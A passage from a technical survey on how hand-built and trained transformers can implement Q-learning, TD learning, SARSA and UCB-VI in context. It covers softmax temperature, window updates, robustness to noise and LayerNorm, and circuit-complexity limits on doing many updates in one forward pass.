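Anand and colleagues therefore recommend separate heads if attention is to produce both the selection marker and the update marker. The selection head can have a low inverse temperature and the update head a high one. The agent must also sample its action from the selection head's probabilities, since taking the most probable action is still greedy. An ε-greedy rule needs no second head, because the random choice happens outside the network.

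*Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) reports that deep Q-networks, which replace the table with a neural network, got higher test scores when only the maximum in the target was replaced with a Boltzmann average. The improvement did not depend on how the agent explored. A transformer with a soft head might therefore sometimes collect more reward than one that follows Q-learning exactly, so reward alone would be poor evidence of which algorithm a transformer runs.

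### Ties between actions

Ties occur from the first step, when every entry in the table is zero. Softmax gives equal weights to actions with equal values, at any temperature. If K actions share the highest value, the weight on each approaches 1/K as the temperature goes to zero. The target is unaffected because the average of K equal values is that same value.

The greedy action is harder to identify when a1 and a2 tie, because the selection marker then receives the average of their embeddings, which is not the embedding of any action. The construction takes the inner product of this average with each action's embedding and returns an action with the largest result. Both a1 and a2 are greedy, so any rule for choosing between them works. But two learners with different rules can take different actions and then observe different transitions, even if both follow Q-learning exactly.

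For a given table, a finite temperature never changes which action has the largest weight, even when two values are nearly tied. With values of 4 and 3.999 and an inverse temperature of 10, the weights are 0.5025 and 0.4975, so the better action still has the larger weight. A finite temperature affects the agent's choices only through the small errors it leaves in the table.

### Q-learning over a window of transitions

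Mo and colleagues start from the SARSA construction and add a softmax layer in front to choose the next action. Their network has two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. The input has one token for each transition, one candidate token for each action in each next state, and a final query token. Two transitions with two actions in each next state therefore make seven tokens. Each transition token has an empty block for results, and the query token holds the number 1 alongside w.

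The first layer uses softmax attention, masked so that each transition attends only to its own candidate actions. The query is the transition's copy of w divided by the temperature τ, and the key for candidate action b is its features φ(s′, b). Their dot product, w · φ(s′, b)/τ, is the candidate's Q-value divided by the temperature. The head averages the candidates' features, weighted by the softmax of these scores, and writes the average, φ̄, into the transition's empty block.

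The head averages the features to get φ̄. Because Q-values are linear in the features, w · φ̄ is the Boltzmann average of the Q-values. In the two-state example with a temperature of 1, φ̄ for the move to s2 is about (0, 0, 0.12, 0.88), and its inner product with w = (1, 0, 2, 4) is again 3.76.

The second layer uses linear attention in the same way as the SARSA construction. The score of each transition for the query token is

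δ = r + γ w · φ̄ − w · φ(s, a)

and the transition's value vector is α φ(s, a). The layer divides the sum by n and adds it to w. Softmax attention would not work here, because its weights are always positive and add up to 1, whereas δ can be negative and its size matters.

In its simplest form, the construction has six nonzero blocks of weights. Two are in the first layer, one for computing the scores and one for copying the features. The other four bring the old value, the next-state value, the reward and the step size into the second layer. Mo and colleagues prove that if any of the six is zero, the network cannot compute the update correctly for every input. For example, if the score block is zero, all candidates get equal weight, and the target uses the next-state value under a policy that picks actions at random.

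Their Theorem 1 has two parts. The first is that, for every temperature above zero, the network computes exactly

w + (α/n) Σ_i [r_i + γ w · φ̄_i − w · φ(s_i, a_i)] φ(s_i, a_i)

where the sum runs over the transitions. Unlike Anand and colleagues' result, this holds without any limit, because the mask sets the weights on all forbidden positions to exactly zero.

The second part concerns the distance to the same update with a true maximum. Let m be the number of actions, K_i the number tied for the best in the i-th next state, and Δ_i the action gap, meaning the difference between the best value and the next lower one. If no Q-value exceeds B_q in absolute value and no feature vector is longer than B_φ, the distance between the two results is at most

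(2αγ B_q B_φ / n) Σ_i ((m − K_i)/K_i) exp(−Δ_i/τ)

The sum leaves out any next state where all actions tie, since the error there is zero. As the temperature falls, the bound shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends on the gaps.

For a window with the running example's two transitions, the gaps are 2 in s2 and 1 in s1. With a step size of 0.5, a discount of 0.9 and a temperature of 0.2, the bound is 0.012, and the actual distance is about 0.0015. Nearly all of that distance comes from s1, where the gap is smaller. The bound is uninformative when a gap is much smaller than the temperature, because the exponential is then close to 1. Anand and colleagues' bound is better in that case because it holds for any gap. Lowering the temperature improves both bounds, but Mo and colleagues find that it also slows the network's training.

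The tabular case follows as a corollary. With one-hot features, the network computes

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + (α/n) Σ_i [r_i + γ Σ_b π_i(b) Q(s′_i, b) − Q(s, a)]

where the sum now includes only the transitions in which the agent took a in s. Entries for pairs that don't occur in the window stay the same. With a single transition in the window, this is the ordinary Q-learning update, except for the soft maximum.

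### One averaged update or several successive ones

When the window contains several transitions, each correction has a weight of only α/n and is computed from the same old Q-values. The table below shows the effect on the running example's two transitions, using hard maxima.

| Method | Q(s1, a1) | Q(s2, a2) |
|---|---|---|
| Before either update | 1 | 4 |
| Two successive updates, α = 0.5 | 2.8 | 3.26 |
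| One window update, α = 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.225 |
| One window update, α = 1 | 2.8 | 2.45 |

At the same step size, the window update moves Q(s1, a1) only half as far, because it averages over two transitions. Doubling the step size restores the full correction to that entry, but Q(s2, a2) is then clearly wrong, because its target still uses the old value of Q(s1, a1). Q(s2, a2) agrees closely in the third row only because a smaller step happens to offset a lower target.

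Scaling up the step size can also make the update overshoot when a state-action pair occurs repeatedly. If the first transition occurred three times in a window and each correction had a weight of 0.5, the three would add up to 1.5 times the gap, and Q(s1, a1) would jump from 1 to 6.4, past its target of 4.6. Successive updates would bring it closer to 4.6 each time without overshooting.

To reproduce successive updates with this network, one can run it on one transition at a time and copy the new w into the next input. The theorem covers only a single pass, with the current w given in the input.

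Averaging does not necessarily make learning worse. Mo and colleagues compared the algorithms on 512 random tasks with nine states and four actions, each for 20,000 steps, and computed the exact expected return of the greedy policy each learned. Window Q-learning with a hard maximum, windows of 20 and a step size of 0.2 had an average return of 0.465. Ordinary Q-learning with the same step size had 0.450, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. When the step size for each entry shrank with the number of visits, ordinary Q-learning reached 0.523, compared with 0.529 for the optimal policy.

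A likely reason is that rewards and next states in these tasks are random, and a constant step size of 0.2 lets the latest few outcomes dominate an entry. In a window of 20, each visit moves its entry by 1% of the gap to its target, so the entry averages over many more outcomes but learns more slowly. The best window length therefore depends on how much experience is available. When Mo and colleagues ran a trained version of their network with windows of 5 instead of 20, its average return rose from 0.488 to 0.519, as it made four times as many updates from the same number of steps.

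## What the constructions assume

The construction by Anand and colleagues assumes infinitely sharp attention, exact arithmetic, orthonormal embeddings and separate blocks for different kinds of information. No trained network has all of these properties, but numerical tests show that the construction tolerates large departures from them. It depends much more on having an input that labels every role and lists every next action, and a memory that lasts from one pass to the next. It also needs vectors that no layer rescales, a known limit on rewards and a fixed list of states.

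### Tests of the hand-wired network

Anand and colleagues set the weights by hand and compared the network with ordinary tabular Q-learning on the same transitions. The network could handle up to eight states and four actions, and used softmax at finite inverse temperatures in place of hard attention. They tested it on 252 random tasks, one for each combination of two to eight states, two to four actions, three step sizes (0.1, 0.2 and 0.5), two discounts (0.9 and 0.95) and two kinds of reward (deterministic, or noisy and negative). Each task had 500 steps of ε-greedy behaviour, and they ran the whole set at nine combinations of inverse temperatures.

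The greedy action always matched that of Q-learning. With the inverse temperature of the maximum head, β_max, at 1,000, the largest error in any Q-value was 0.00019. It fell to 0.000013 at 10,000 and to 0.0000011 at 100,000. Even the error at 1,000, which could build up over 500 steps, was about a sixth of the worst-case bound for a single soft maximum over four actions. The other heads only fetch information from known places, and raising their inverse temperature from 50 to 10,000 made no difference.

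Anand and colleagues call this a single network, but the tests include six combinations of step size α and discount γ, and both numbers are in the weights, so there must be six sets of weights with the same layout. They differ in the second feed-forward network, which multiplies the reward, the best next value and the old entry by α, αγ and −α and adds the results. For a step size of 0.5 and a discount of 0.9, these coefficients are 0.5, 0.45 and −0.5. The constant C in the ReLU units also depends on the discount, but any larger value works too, so all six sets can use the largest C.

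One set of weights could cover all six combinations if the input had an extra token identifying the combination. The second feed-forward network would then need a separate group of units for each combination, for a total of 96 units instead of 16. Arbitrary step sizes and discounts would be harder to support, because the network would have to multiply two variable numbers, which ReLU units can only approximate.

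### Softer attention and noise

For the robustness tests, Anand and colleagues used tasks with six states and three actions, a step size of 0.1 and a discount of 0.9. They averaged each result over 20 tasks of 500 steps.

Softer attention did little harm. With the fetching heads at an inverse temperature of 50, the error in the Q-values was 8 × 10⁻⁹. At that setting, the head that fetches an action's column gives the right slot a score of 50 and the start marker a score of 25, so the start marker's weight is about 10⁻¹¹. The maximum head had an error of 0.0018 at the same inverse temperature, and the greedy action matched at least 98.9% of the time at every setting above 1. Standard language models use the same softmax and can learn large gaps between scores, so sharp attention is not an obstacle for them in principle.

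Noise matters more. Anand and colleagues added random noise to every vector after each attention and feed-forward step. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 produced an error of 0.0036 in the Q-values, 0.0001 produced 0.036, and 0.001 produced 0.28. These errors are hundreds of times larger than the noise, though the greedy action still matched at least 99.3% of the time.

Part of the amplification probably comes from the ReLU gate, the pair of units that outputs a Q-value x or replaces it with zero. Its selector e should be exactly 0 or 1, and C multiplies any error in it. If rewards are at most 1, C is 20 in these tests, so a selector of 1.0001 can shift the result by 0.002. The shift then goes into the table and affects later targets. Sharp attention also amplifies noise, because the inverse temperature multiplies the scores, so Anand and colleagues recommend moderate values.

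Rounding has a similar effect. Many language models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring numbers around 10 are 0.0625 apart. Adding a correction of 0.03 to an entry of 10 therefore leaves it unchanged. With a step size of 0.1, the entry would stop changing once it was within 0.3 of its target. Random rounding avoids this by rounding up or down with probabilities that make the result correct on average. Anand and colleagues needed it when they compressed the memory of a network trained on a different task, which was to combine the predictions of several experts. With random rounding to 10 bits per number, that network performed almost as well as at full precision.

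### Embeddings that overlap

In the earlier example of overlapping embeddings, u(s1) = (1, 0) and u(s2) = (0.6, 0.8), so the column with values 1 and 2 becomes the slot (2.2, 1.6). A *tied* read-out takes the slot's inner product with each state's embedding, which gives 2.2 for s1 and 2.6 for s2 instead of 1 and 2.

A *dual* read-out uses a different vector for each state, chosen to have an inner product of 1 with that state's embedding and 0 with all others. Here these vectors are (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25):

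(1, −0.75) · (2.2, 1.6) = 2.2 − 1.2 = 1

(0, 1.25) · (2.2, 1.6) = 2

Such vectors exist whenever the embeddings are linearly independent. The inverse of the embedding matrix gives them, or its pseudo-inverse if the matrix isn't square. Anand and colleagues apply the same correction to every weight matrix in the network.

The tasks need 15 tokens. With random embeddings, the dual read-out was exact at every embedding length tested from 16 up. With noise, it matched the orthonormal network once the embeddings were moderately longer than the minimum. The tied read-out had an error above 4 throughout, which makes the table useless if rewards are at most 1 and no true entry can exceed 10.

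Even with long embeddings, the tied read-out can produce sizeable errors, because random vectors in high dimensions are only nearly orthogonal. At a length of 16,384, two of them typically have an inner product of about 0.008. The gate can turn an error of that size in a selector into an error of 0.16 in the result, which the network writes into the table and reads again at the next step.

The dual read-out also corrects for overlap between the blocks of a vector. The network was exact even when directions in different blocks had cosines of up to 0.5. At a noise level of 0.0001, this much overlap raised the error only from 0.036 to 0.043. With the tied read-out, errors already built up at a cosine of 0.01.

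The construction therefore requires linear independence, not orthogonality. A standard language model's token vectors cannot all be linearly independent, because it has more tokens than dimensions. The smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has 50,257 tokens and vectors of length 768. But a task with a few dozen states only needs independent vectors for those states, the actions and the markers. The weights would also have to contain the matching reading vectors, so the list of state tokens would have to be the same in every task.

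### What the input and the loop supply

A program has to run the network at each step, prepare its input and use its output. The table below shows how the two Q-learning constructions divide the work between the program and the network.

| Job | Anand and colleagues | Mo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Describe states and actions | Input: one token each | Input: a feature vector for each pair |
| List the possible next actions | Input | Input |
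| Match next actions to their transition | Network, using markers and positions | Fixed attention mask |
| Find the best next value | Network | Network |
| Compute the correction | Network | Network |
| Add it to the right entry | Network finds the state, loop finds the action | Network |
| Keep the table for the next pass | Loop | Loop |
| Choose the agent's action | Network gives the greedy action, loop adds exploration | Loop |

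In the network by Anand and colleagues, markers in the input identify which state is which. The action just taken comes two places after the current-pair marker, and a head in the second layer locates it using the marker's name, which is stored in the action token's buffer. The input also repeats the next state before every possible action, so each action token's state is exactly one place back. Without this repetition, the network would have to copy the next state to each action itself. A prompt to a language model can contain the same labels and lists in words.

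Because of the causal mask, the slots at the beginning of the input cannot receive information from the update marker at the end, so the loop outside the network has to choose the slot and write the result into it. A network could instead output all the new columns at the end of the sequence, and the loop would only have to copy them, but this would probably require another layer.

The order of events also differs slightly from textbook Q-learning. The network selects the next greedy action in the same pass that computes the correction, so it uses the uncorrected table. This matters only when the agent stays in the same state, because otherwise the corrected entry belongs to the state it has just left. A second pass before acting would restore the usual order.

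Mo and colleagues' input has 101 tokens with their usual window of 20 transitions and four actions, and 21 of those tokens contain a copy of the current parameter vector w. The network compares actions to compute the target but returns only the new w. The loop outside the network then computes the Q-values again from w to choose the agent's action.

Their mask is also incompatible with a standard language model, because it lets each transition token attend to its candidate actions, which come later in the sequence, and a causal mask would block this. Placing the candidates first would fix the problem, but the attention scores would then have to prevent each transition from attending to the candidates of earlier transitions. The other construction does this with markers and positions. The second layer's linear attention is also nonstandard for a language model.

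The constructions differ most from ordinary language models in their memory between passes. An ordinary language model receives tokens, not vectors that an earlier pass has revised. It can reuse the keys and values stored for earlier text, but it only adds to them and never changes them. To keep a Q-table, it would have to write the table out as text or recompute it from the transcript. Text can hold a useful summary. When Anand and colleagues let the language model DeepSeek-V3 keep a note between rounds of the expert-prediction task, it recorded how often each expert had been right.

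### Vectors that keep their scale

Both constructions leave out LayerNorm, and the theorem by Anand and colleagues explicitly excludes it. Most transformers apply LayerNorm to each position's vector before attention and before the feed-forward network. It subtracts the mean of the vector's components, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift.

LayerNorm's division can change the greedy action. Suppose the slot for a1 contains the values 10 and 3 for s1 and s2, and the slot for a2 contains 0 and 2. Each slot also has a position code of norm 1. If we ignore the mean subtraction and a common factor, LayerNorm divides the first slot by √(10² + 3² + 1²) ≈ 10.5 and the second by √(0² + 2² + 1²) ≈ 2.2. The values for s2 become 0.29 and 0.89, so the greedy action in s2 changes from a1 to a2 because a1's high value in s1 increased the divisor for its whole slot.

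Storing a large constant in a spare component of every slot would reduce the problem. With a constant of 1,000, the first slot's length is about 1,000.05, so its values are only about 0.005% too small after rescaling. (Storing a negative copy of every component would keep the mean at zero.) But the constant would make the implementation approximate even with perfectly hard attention, and more sensitive to rounding.

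Nearly all large language models have LayerNorm or a close variant, so they do not meet this condition as they stand. This may matter less than it seems, because LayerNorm can be removed from at least some trained models. Baroni and Schaeffer (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed all LayerNorm operations from every size of GPT-2 through additional training. They did this in steps, because removing all the operations at once destabilised the models. The largest model's prediction loss rose by only 0.03.

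*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) describes a method that gradually fades out the normalisation operations, and reports losses in the same range for all four sizes of GPT-2 when the final LayerNorm stays in place. These results make a language model without normalisation plausible, at least at the scale of GPT-2. They do not show whether a model with normalisation can do accurate arithmetic on a stored table.

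### Known rewards, step sizes and states

The ReLU gate works only for numbers between −C and C, so whoever sets the weights must know the largest possible reward. Suppose C is 20, but rewards are larger than expected and an action's value reaches 25 in s1 and 2 in s2. When the network reads the value for s2, the closed gate for s1 should output 0 but outputs ReLU(25 − 20) = 5, so the network reads 7 instead of 2. A larger C prevents this but makes the network more sensitive to noise.

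Mo and colleagues' network has no such gate. Its soft update is exact for values of any size, and they assume bounds on the features and Q-values only to estimate its distance from the hard maximum. A language model has no guarantee about the range of rewards either, but a program that knows the range could rescale the rewards before passing them to the model.

Both constructions fix the step size and discount. The prompt of a language model with fixed weights can still specify how much future rewards should count, but neither construction has an input for that. A step size that shrinks with experience would require the network to store how often each action had been tried in each state and divide by that count. Ordinary Q-learning did much better with a shrinking step size in Mo and colleagues' tests, so the constant step size is a practical disadvantage.

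Both tabular constructions also need a finite list of states in advance, which is common in the field. *Transformers as Decision Makers (2023)* describes an earlier construction for in-context reinforcement learning that also relies on bounded rewards and a finite set of states. That construction keeps counts for combinations of step, state, action and next state, so its vectors grow in proportion to HS²A, where H is the length of an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The vectors of Anand and colleagues grow only with S + A.

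A single token in a language model rarely represents a whole state. A position in a board game may take dozens of tokens to describe, and two descriptions of the same position may use different words. The model would first have to map every description of a position to the same single vector before the lookup in either construction could begin.

### Whether outside help undermines the claim

A transformer that relies on an outside loop can still count as implementing Q-learning, as long as the claim specifies how the work is divided between them. Every reinforcement learning program relies on something outside itself to execute actions and report rewards, and an ordinary computer program relies on memory that it doesn't contain. The definition of exact implementation makes the division explicit by specifying how the table is encoded and what each pass must return.

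In the construction by Anand and colleagues, the loop does very little that is specific to Q-learning. It adds a vector to a slot, and they use the same operation to run the weighted majority algorithm, which combines expert predictions and has no states or bootstrapping. With different weights, the same loop could also run SARSA, provided the loop put the agent's actual next action in the position that normally holds the greedy one. The network computes the maximum, applies the discount and makes the comparison with the old entry. If the loop computed the maximum and the network only added the result to the table, the claim that the transformer implements Q-learning would be much weaker.

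The input format is more closely tied to the algorithm. SARSA does not need a list of all next actions, and Mo and colleagues' mask specifies exactly which actions the maximum should compare. The network still has to find the best action, but the list and the mask supply information about which actions were available and which state they belong to. A model that learns from ordinary text or raw experience would also have to infer this information.

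## How many updates fit in one forward pass

The two Q-learning constructions make one update per pass. Other constructions put the whole history in the prompt and perform one round of updates in each layer, so a deep network can perform several rounds in a single pass. Most of these evaluate a fixed policy, which is easier than Q-learning.

### Temporal-difference learning in a stack of layers

*Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2025) presents the basic design. The network uses linear attention and estimates a state's value under a fixed policy as w · φ(s), where φ(s) is a feature vector of length d. The prompt is a matrix with one column for each of the n transitions and a last column for the query state, whose value the network should output.

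| Rows | Column for transition j | Query column |
|---|---|---|
| First d rows | φ_j, features of the state just left | φ_q, features of the queried state |
| Next d rows | γφ′_j, discounted features of the next state | 0 |
| Last row | the reward r_j | 0 |

Each layer has two weight matrices. The value matrix is zero except for a 1 in its bottom right corner, so each transition contributes only the number in its last row, y_i. The score matrix has two nonzero blocks, −cI and cI, where I is the identity matrix and c sets the step size. With these blocks, the score of transition i for column j is −c φ_i · (φ_j − γφ′_j). A fixed mask keeps the query out of the sum, and the layer divides the result by n. The last row therefore changes as follows:

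y_j ← y_j − (c/n) Σ_i y_i φ_i · (φ_j − γφ′_j)

This update is equivalent to a batch TD step. Suppose y_j is the current TD error of transition j, r_j + γ w · φ′_j − w · φ_j. This is true at the start, when w is zero and y_j is the reward. A batch TD step adds Δw = (c/n) Σ_i y_i φ_i to w, which lowers the error of transition j by Δw · (φ_j − γφ′_j). The layer subtracts exactly this amount from y_j, so the last row still holds the correct TD errors afterward, and the same argument applies to the next layer. The query column has no reward and no next state, so its last entry is −w · φ_q. The network reverses the sign and outputs the value.

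The residual stream contains only the remaining error of each transition and the value of the queried state, so the vector w never appears in the network. Wang and colleagues ran a 15-layer version with these weights on 300 random tasks that differed in their states, rewards and policies, and its error fell as the context grew.

### Value moves back one state per layer

In an example chain, the agent moves from s1 to s2, from s2 to s3, and from s3 to the end, and only the last move earns a reward, which is 1. The discount is 0.9, the states have one-hot features, and the end has a feature vector of zeros. The history contains each transition once, and the query is s1. Setting c to 3, the number of transitions, makes every layer close the full gap.

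| After layer | TD errors at s1, s2, s3 | Implied values of s1, s2, s3 | Output for s1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0, 0.9, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.81, 0, 0 | 0, 0.9, 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.81, 0.9, 1 | 0.81 |

The first layer corrects the value of s3, which creates an error at s2 because its successor now has a nonzero value. The second layer corrects s2 and creates an error at s1. Only the third layer changes the output. With c at 1, the reward also reaches s1 at the third layer, but the output is 0.03 instead of 0.81. On a chain of 16 states, a 15-layer network would still output zero for the first state.

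Q-learning with a step size of 1 would need three trips through the chain to reach the same values, because on the first trip it updates s1 and s2 before it reaches the reward. The stack needs only one trip because it processes the data from that trip three times.

Different weights or a different mask can evaluate a fixed policy in fewer layers. The proof by Wang and colleagues allows any matrix C in place of cI, and the right matrix would give all three values in one layer. But that matrix depends on which state follows which, so a network with those weights would fail on a chain with a different order. They also show that with a different mask, the same weights implement TD(λ), a variant in which each error also corrects the states visited before it, by an amount that decays with each step back. With a decay factor of 0.9, the first layer gives the correct values for the whole chain. Q-learning's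 target assumes greedy actions from the next state onwards, so Q-learning can pass a later error back only across steps on which the agent acted greedily.

The construction also needs attention in both directions. In the first layer, the column for s2 reads the error at s3, which comes later in the history. A causal mask would block that, so the unmodified stack would not work in the kind of transformer that generates text.

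### The same idea with softmax attention

*Beyond Linear Attention* replaces linear attention with softmax attention and stores the values explicitly. Each column has the state's features, the reward and two memory cells, one for the state's current value and one for the discounted value of the next state. The value matrix combines the reward and the two cells with coefficients 1, 1 and −1, so each transition contributes its TD error. The attention weights depend on how similar the features of two states are. A layer adds to the value of state s

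Σ_k K(s_k, s) δ_k

where δ_k is the TD error of the k-th transition, s_k is the state it started from, and K(s_k, s) is its softmax weight. A second head computes the same sums, multiplies them by the discount and shifts them one column to the left, which updates the next-state value in the preceding transition. The shift is a fixed matrix and not part of ordinary attention.

Softmax weights are never zero, so every state receives some of the corrections meant for other states. The convergence proof therefore requires the total weight m on a state's own transitions to exceed (1 + γ)/2, which is 0.95 for a discount γ of 0.9. If every value is wrong by at most 1, then after one layer at most 1 − m of the state's own error remains, interference from other states adds at most 1 − m, and error in the next-state values adds at most γ. The total is at most 2(1 − m) + γ, which is below 1 only if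 m exceeds (1 + γ)/2.

The three-state chain does not meet this condition with one-hot features. Each state has a score of 1 with itself and 0 with the others, so its own weight is e/(e + 2), or about 0.58. The gap between the scores would have to be above 3.6, which requires longer feature vectors or larger weights. Even when the condition holds, the guaranteed convergence is slow. Each layer multiplies the theorem's bound on the error by 1 − C, where C is smaller than (1 − γ)/2. For a discount of 0.9, this factor is above 0.95, so guaranteeing a reduction of the initial error to 1% of its value takes at least 90 layers, though the actual error may fall faster. A further error term depends on the length of the history, and more layers do not reduce it.

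### From evaluating a policy to improving it

Neither of these stacks chooses actions. Adding a maximum to the linear version is difficult because storing only TD errors works only if every error is linear in w. With a maximum in the target, a change in w can change which next action is best, and the old error isn't enough to determine whether it has. The network would have to keep a separate value for every candidate action and compare them again in each round. Mo and colleagues' two layers make such a comparison once, using the copies of w in the transition tokens, but afterwards the new w is only in the final token. A stack of these layers would need an additional step to refresh the copies before each round.

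The SARSA construction by Liang and Lai improves a policy over many passes. Each pass returns a new w, which a program outside the network uses to act and collect the next trajectory. Repeating the SARSA update in further layers would be less useful, because the data would still come from the old policy, and the extra layers would evaluate that policy more accurately without improving it. Q-learning, by contrast, is off-policy, so it can reuse old data repeatedly and still move towards the optimal policy, provided the data cover the relevant actions.

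Liang and Lai also construct an actor-critic update. Actor-critic methods keep two sets of parameters, one for the values of states and one for the probabilities of actions. A single head of linear attention updates both. It computes each transition's TD error once, as the attention score, and multiplies it by two vectors. One is the state's features, which corrects the values. The other is

g_i = φ_π(s_i, a_i) − Σ_b π(b | s_i) φ_π(s_i, b)

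where φ_π describes state-action pairs and π is the current policy. Adding a multiple of g_i to the policy parameters makes action a_i more likely in s_i. If the outcome was better than expected, the TD error is positive and the action gains probability. The prompt contains every g_i ready-made, including the average over actions, so the network itself never compares actions. When Liang and Lai gave a network the raw policy features instead, training no longer recovered the exact update.

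### Planning from counts

The construction that comes closest to solving a whole task in one pass uses a different algorithm. Licong Lin, Yu Bai and Song Mei, in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, build a transformer that runs UCB-VI, a model-based method for tasks with episodes of fixed length H. UCB-VI counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, and estimates the transition probabilities from these counts. It then works backwards from the end of the episode:

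Q_h(s, a) = min{H, r_h(s, a) + b_h(s, a) + Σ_s′ P_h(s′ | s, a) max Q_{h+1}(s′, ·)}

Here h is the step within the episode, P_h is the estimated transition probability, and b_h is an exploration bonus, which is larger for actions the agent has rarely tried.

The network uses four layers to count, one to turn the counts into probabilities, two for each of the H steps of the backward calculation, and three to read out the action values for the current state, for a total of 2H + 8. According to the theorem, the network's action probabilities equal those of a soft version of UCB-VI, which draws actions from a softmax over the Q-values.

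Attention here is causal, and the whole calculation takes place in the vector at the last position. That vector must hold the entire model of the task, so its length grows with HS²A for S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. For nine states, four actions and 10 steps, HS²A is 3,240, before constant factors. The feed-forward network is larger still. It cannot divide, so it looks up each fraction using a separate hidden unit for every pair of counts that could occur. Its width grows with K²HS²A, where K is the number of episodes, and reaches about 32 million units for 100 episodes.

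The published proof computes the maximum incorrectly. It uses one ReLU layer that takes the first action's value and adds every increase from one action to the next. This is correct for two actions, but for three actions with values of 1, 0 and 1, it gives 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 instead of 1. Comparing the actions in pairs over several layers fixes the error but requires more depth. With four actions, each backward step takes three layers instead of two, for a total of 3H + 8 layers.

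| Construction | One round | Rounds repeat over | Effect on the policy | Maximum over actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Batch TD step | Layers | Evaluates it | None |
| *Beyond Linear Attention* | Weighted softmax TD step | Layers | Evaluates it | None |
| Liang and Lai | SARSA or actor-critic update | Passes | Improves it | None |
| *Transformers as Decision Makers* | One step of backward planning | Layers | Computes a new one | Yes |
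| Mo and colleagues | Window Q-learning update | Passes | Improves it | Soft |

Unlike TD learning and SARSA, UCB-VI takes a maximum over actions, and it also computes values from the estimated values of next states. But it recomputes all its values from the counts instead of correcting stored entries with a step size. The order of the episodes doesn't affect those counts, but it does affect Q-learning's table, as in the two-state example.

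### What a fixed depth rules out

This dependence on order is the main obstacle to running Q-learning on a long history in one pass. The direct method applies T updates one after another, so it needs T layers if each layer performs one update. A network with 100 layers could process at most 100 transitions this way.

But a transformer can sometimes compute a sequence of dependent steps in fewer layers than there are steps. A TD update for a fixed policy has the form w ← Mw + b, where the matrix M and the vector b depend only on the transition. Two such updates combine into one of the same form, with matrix M₂M₁ and vector M₂b₁ + b₂. A network that could multiply these matrices could combine 1,000 updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, reaching the same result as the sequential algorithm after 10 rounds.

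Q-learning doesn't allow this shortcut in the same form. Its update is also linear once the best next action is known, but which action is best depends on all the earlier updates. A summary of a block of k updates might have to cover up to A^k patterns of best actions, or it could list the outcome for every possible starting table. With 16-bit entries, the two-state table has 2^64 possible settings, so that list would be too long to use in practice. These are reasons to doubt that a compact shortcut exists, but they don't rule one out.

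Complexity theory offers a more general limit. It models parallel computation with circuits, and *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) describes a circuit's depth as its running time on an ideal, fully parallel computer. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve when their gates can check whether a majority of their inputs are 1. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, prove that such circuits can simulate any transformer that has a fixed number of layers and computes with numbers of on the order of log n bits, where n is the input length. The circuit's depth is proportional to the number of layers and does not grow with n.

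A family of circuits can in principle have an unrelated design for every input length, which could even let it solve problems that no computer program can. The result therefore also requires a simple procedure that generates all the circuits. Merrill and Sabharwal's *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) strengthens the result by showing that an especially restricted procedure is enough.

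So no transformer of this kind can solve a problem outside TC⁰ in one pass for all input lengths. Applying this to Q-learning would require proving that computing the final table from a history lies outside TC⁰, and such proofs are difficult. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) meets the same difficulty in a different problem, where a student's mastery of basic concepts determines their mastery of advanced ones through a deep tree of prerequisites. It leaves open whether general TC⁰ circuits can solve that problem.

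The theorem is also asymptotic, so it doesn't give the number of updates a 12-layer network can perform or rule out one that handles every history up to some given length. The theorem doesn't apply to a network that runs repeatedly and feeds its output back in.

### Solving a task and running Q-learning are different problems

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proves that computing an optimal policy is P-complete for tasks with a finite horizon, discounted rewards or average costs. P-complete problems are the hardest of those solvable in polynomial time. If one had a very fast parallel algorithm, every problem solvable in polynomial time would have one too, which most researchers consider unlikely.

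Together with the theorem on transformers, this gives a conditional limit. If a transformer with fixed depth and log-precision numbers could compute an optimal policy from the description of any Markov decision process, every problem solvable in polynomial time would have a highly parallel algorithm. The transformer for UCB-VI is consistent with this limit because its depth grows with episode length.

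The limit does not carry over to Q-learning. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis study a problem whose input is a complete list of rewards and transition probabilities and whose output must be optimal. Q-learning instead takes a history and outputs whatever table the updates produce, which may be far from optimal, for example because a short history may not visit every state. Finding the optimal policy could therefore be hard in parallel while computing the result of a given series of Q-learning updates is easy, or the other way round. A hardness result for Q-learning would need its own proof, with the history as the input.

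Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also show that deterministic tasks have very fast parallel solutions. A network could first work out the result of every two-step path, then join these into four-step paths, then eight-step paths and so on. Ten rounds would cover a chain of 1,000 states. In the three-state chain, values therefore move back one state per layer because of how TD learning works, not because of a general limit on transformers. A trained network that finds good values in a few layers may be using a shortcut like this instead of a series of TD or Q-learning updates.

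### Adding passes instead of layers

A network can also perform more updates by running more forward passes. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) does this with a single layer of linear attention. The prompt contains the transitions and a column for w, which starts at zero. Each pass performs one batch TD step on the latest w and appends the result as a new column. The older versions stay in the prompt but have no effect, because their feature rows are zero. On the three-state chain, three passes would give the same values as three layers.

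They call this chain of thought, although each intermediate step is a vector of real numbers instead of the text a language model usually writes before its answer. They prove that, for a small enough step size, the error shrinks geometrically with the number of steps until it reaches a floor. The floor exists because a finite history only approximates the task, and a longer history lowers the floor. The method still evaluates a fixed policy and keeps the entire history in the prompt.

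The number of rounds then no longer depends on the network's depth. In the layered constructions, depth fixes the number of rounds even if the agent runs the network thousands of times, because every pass starts again from w = 0. After 1,000 steps in a task, a 15-layer TD network has more data, but its output still comes from only 15 rounds.

### The cost of rereading the history

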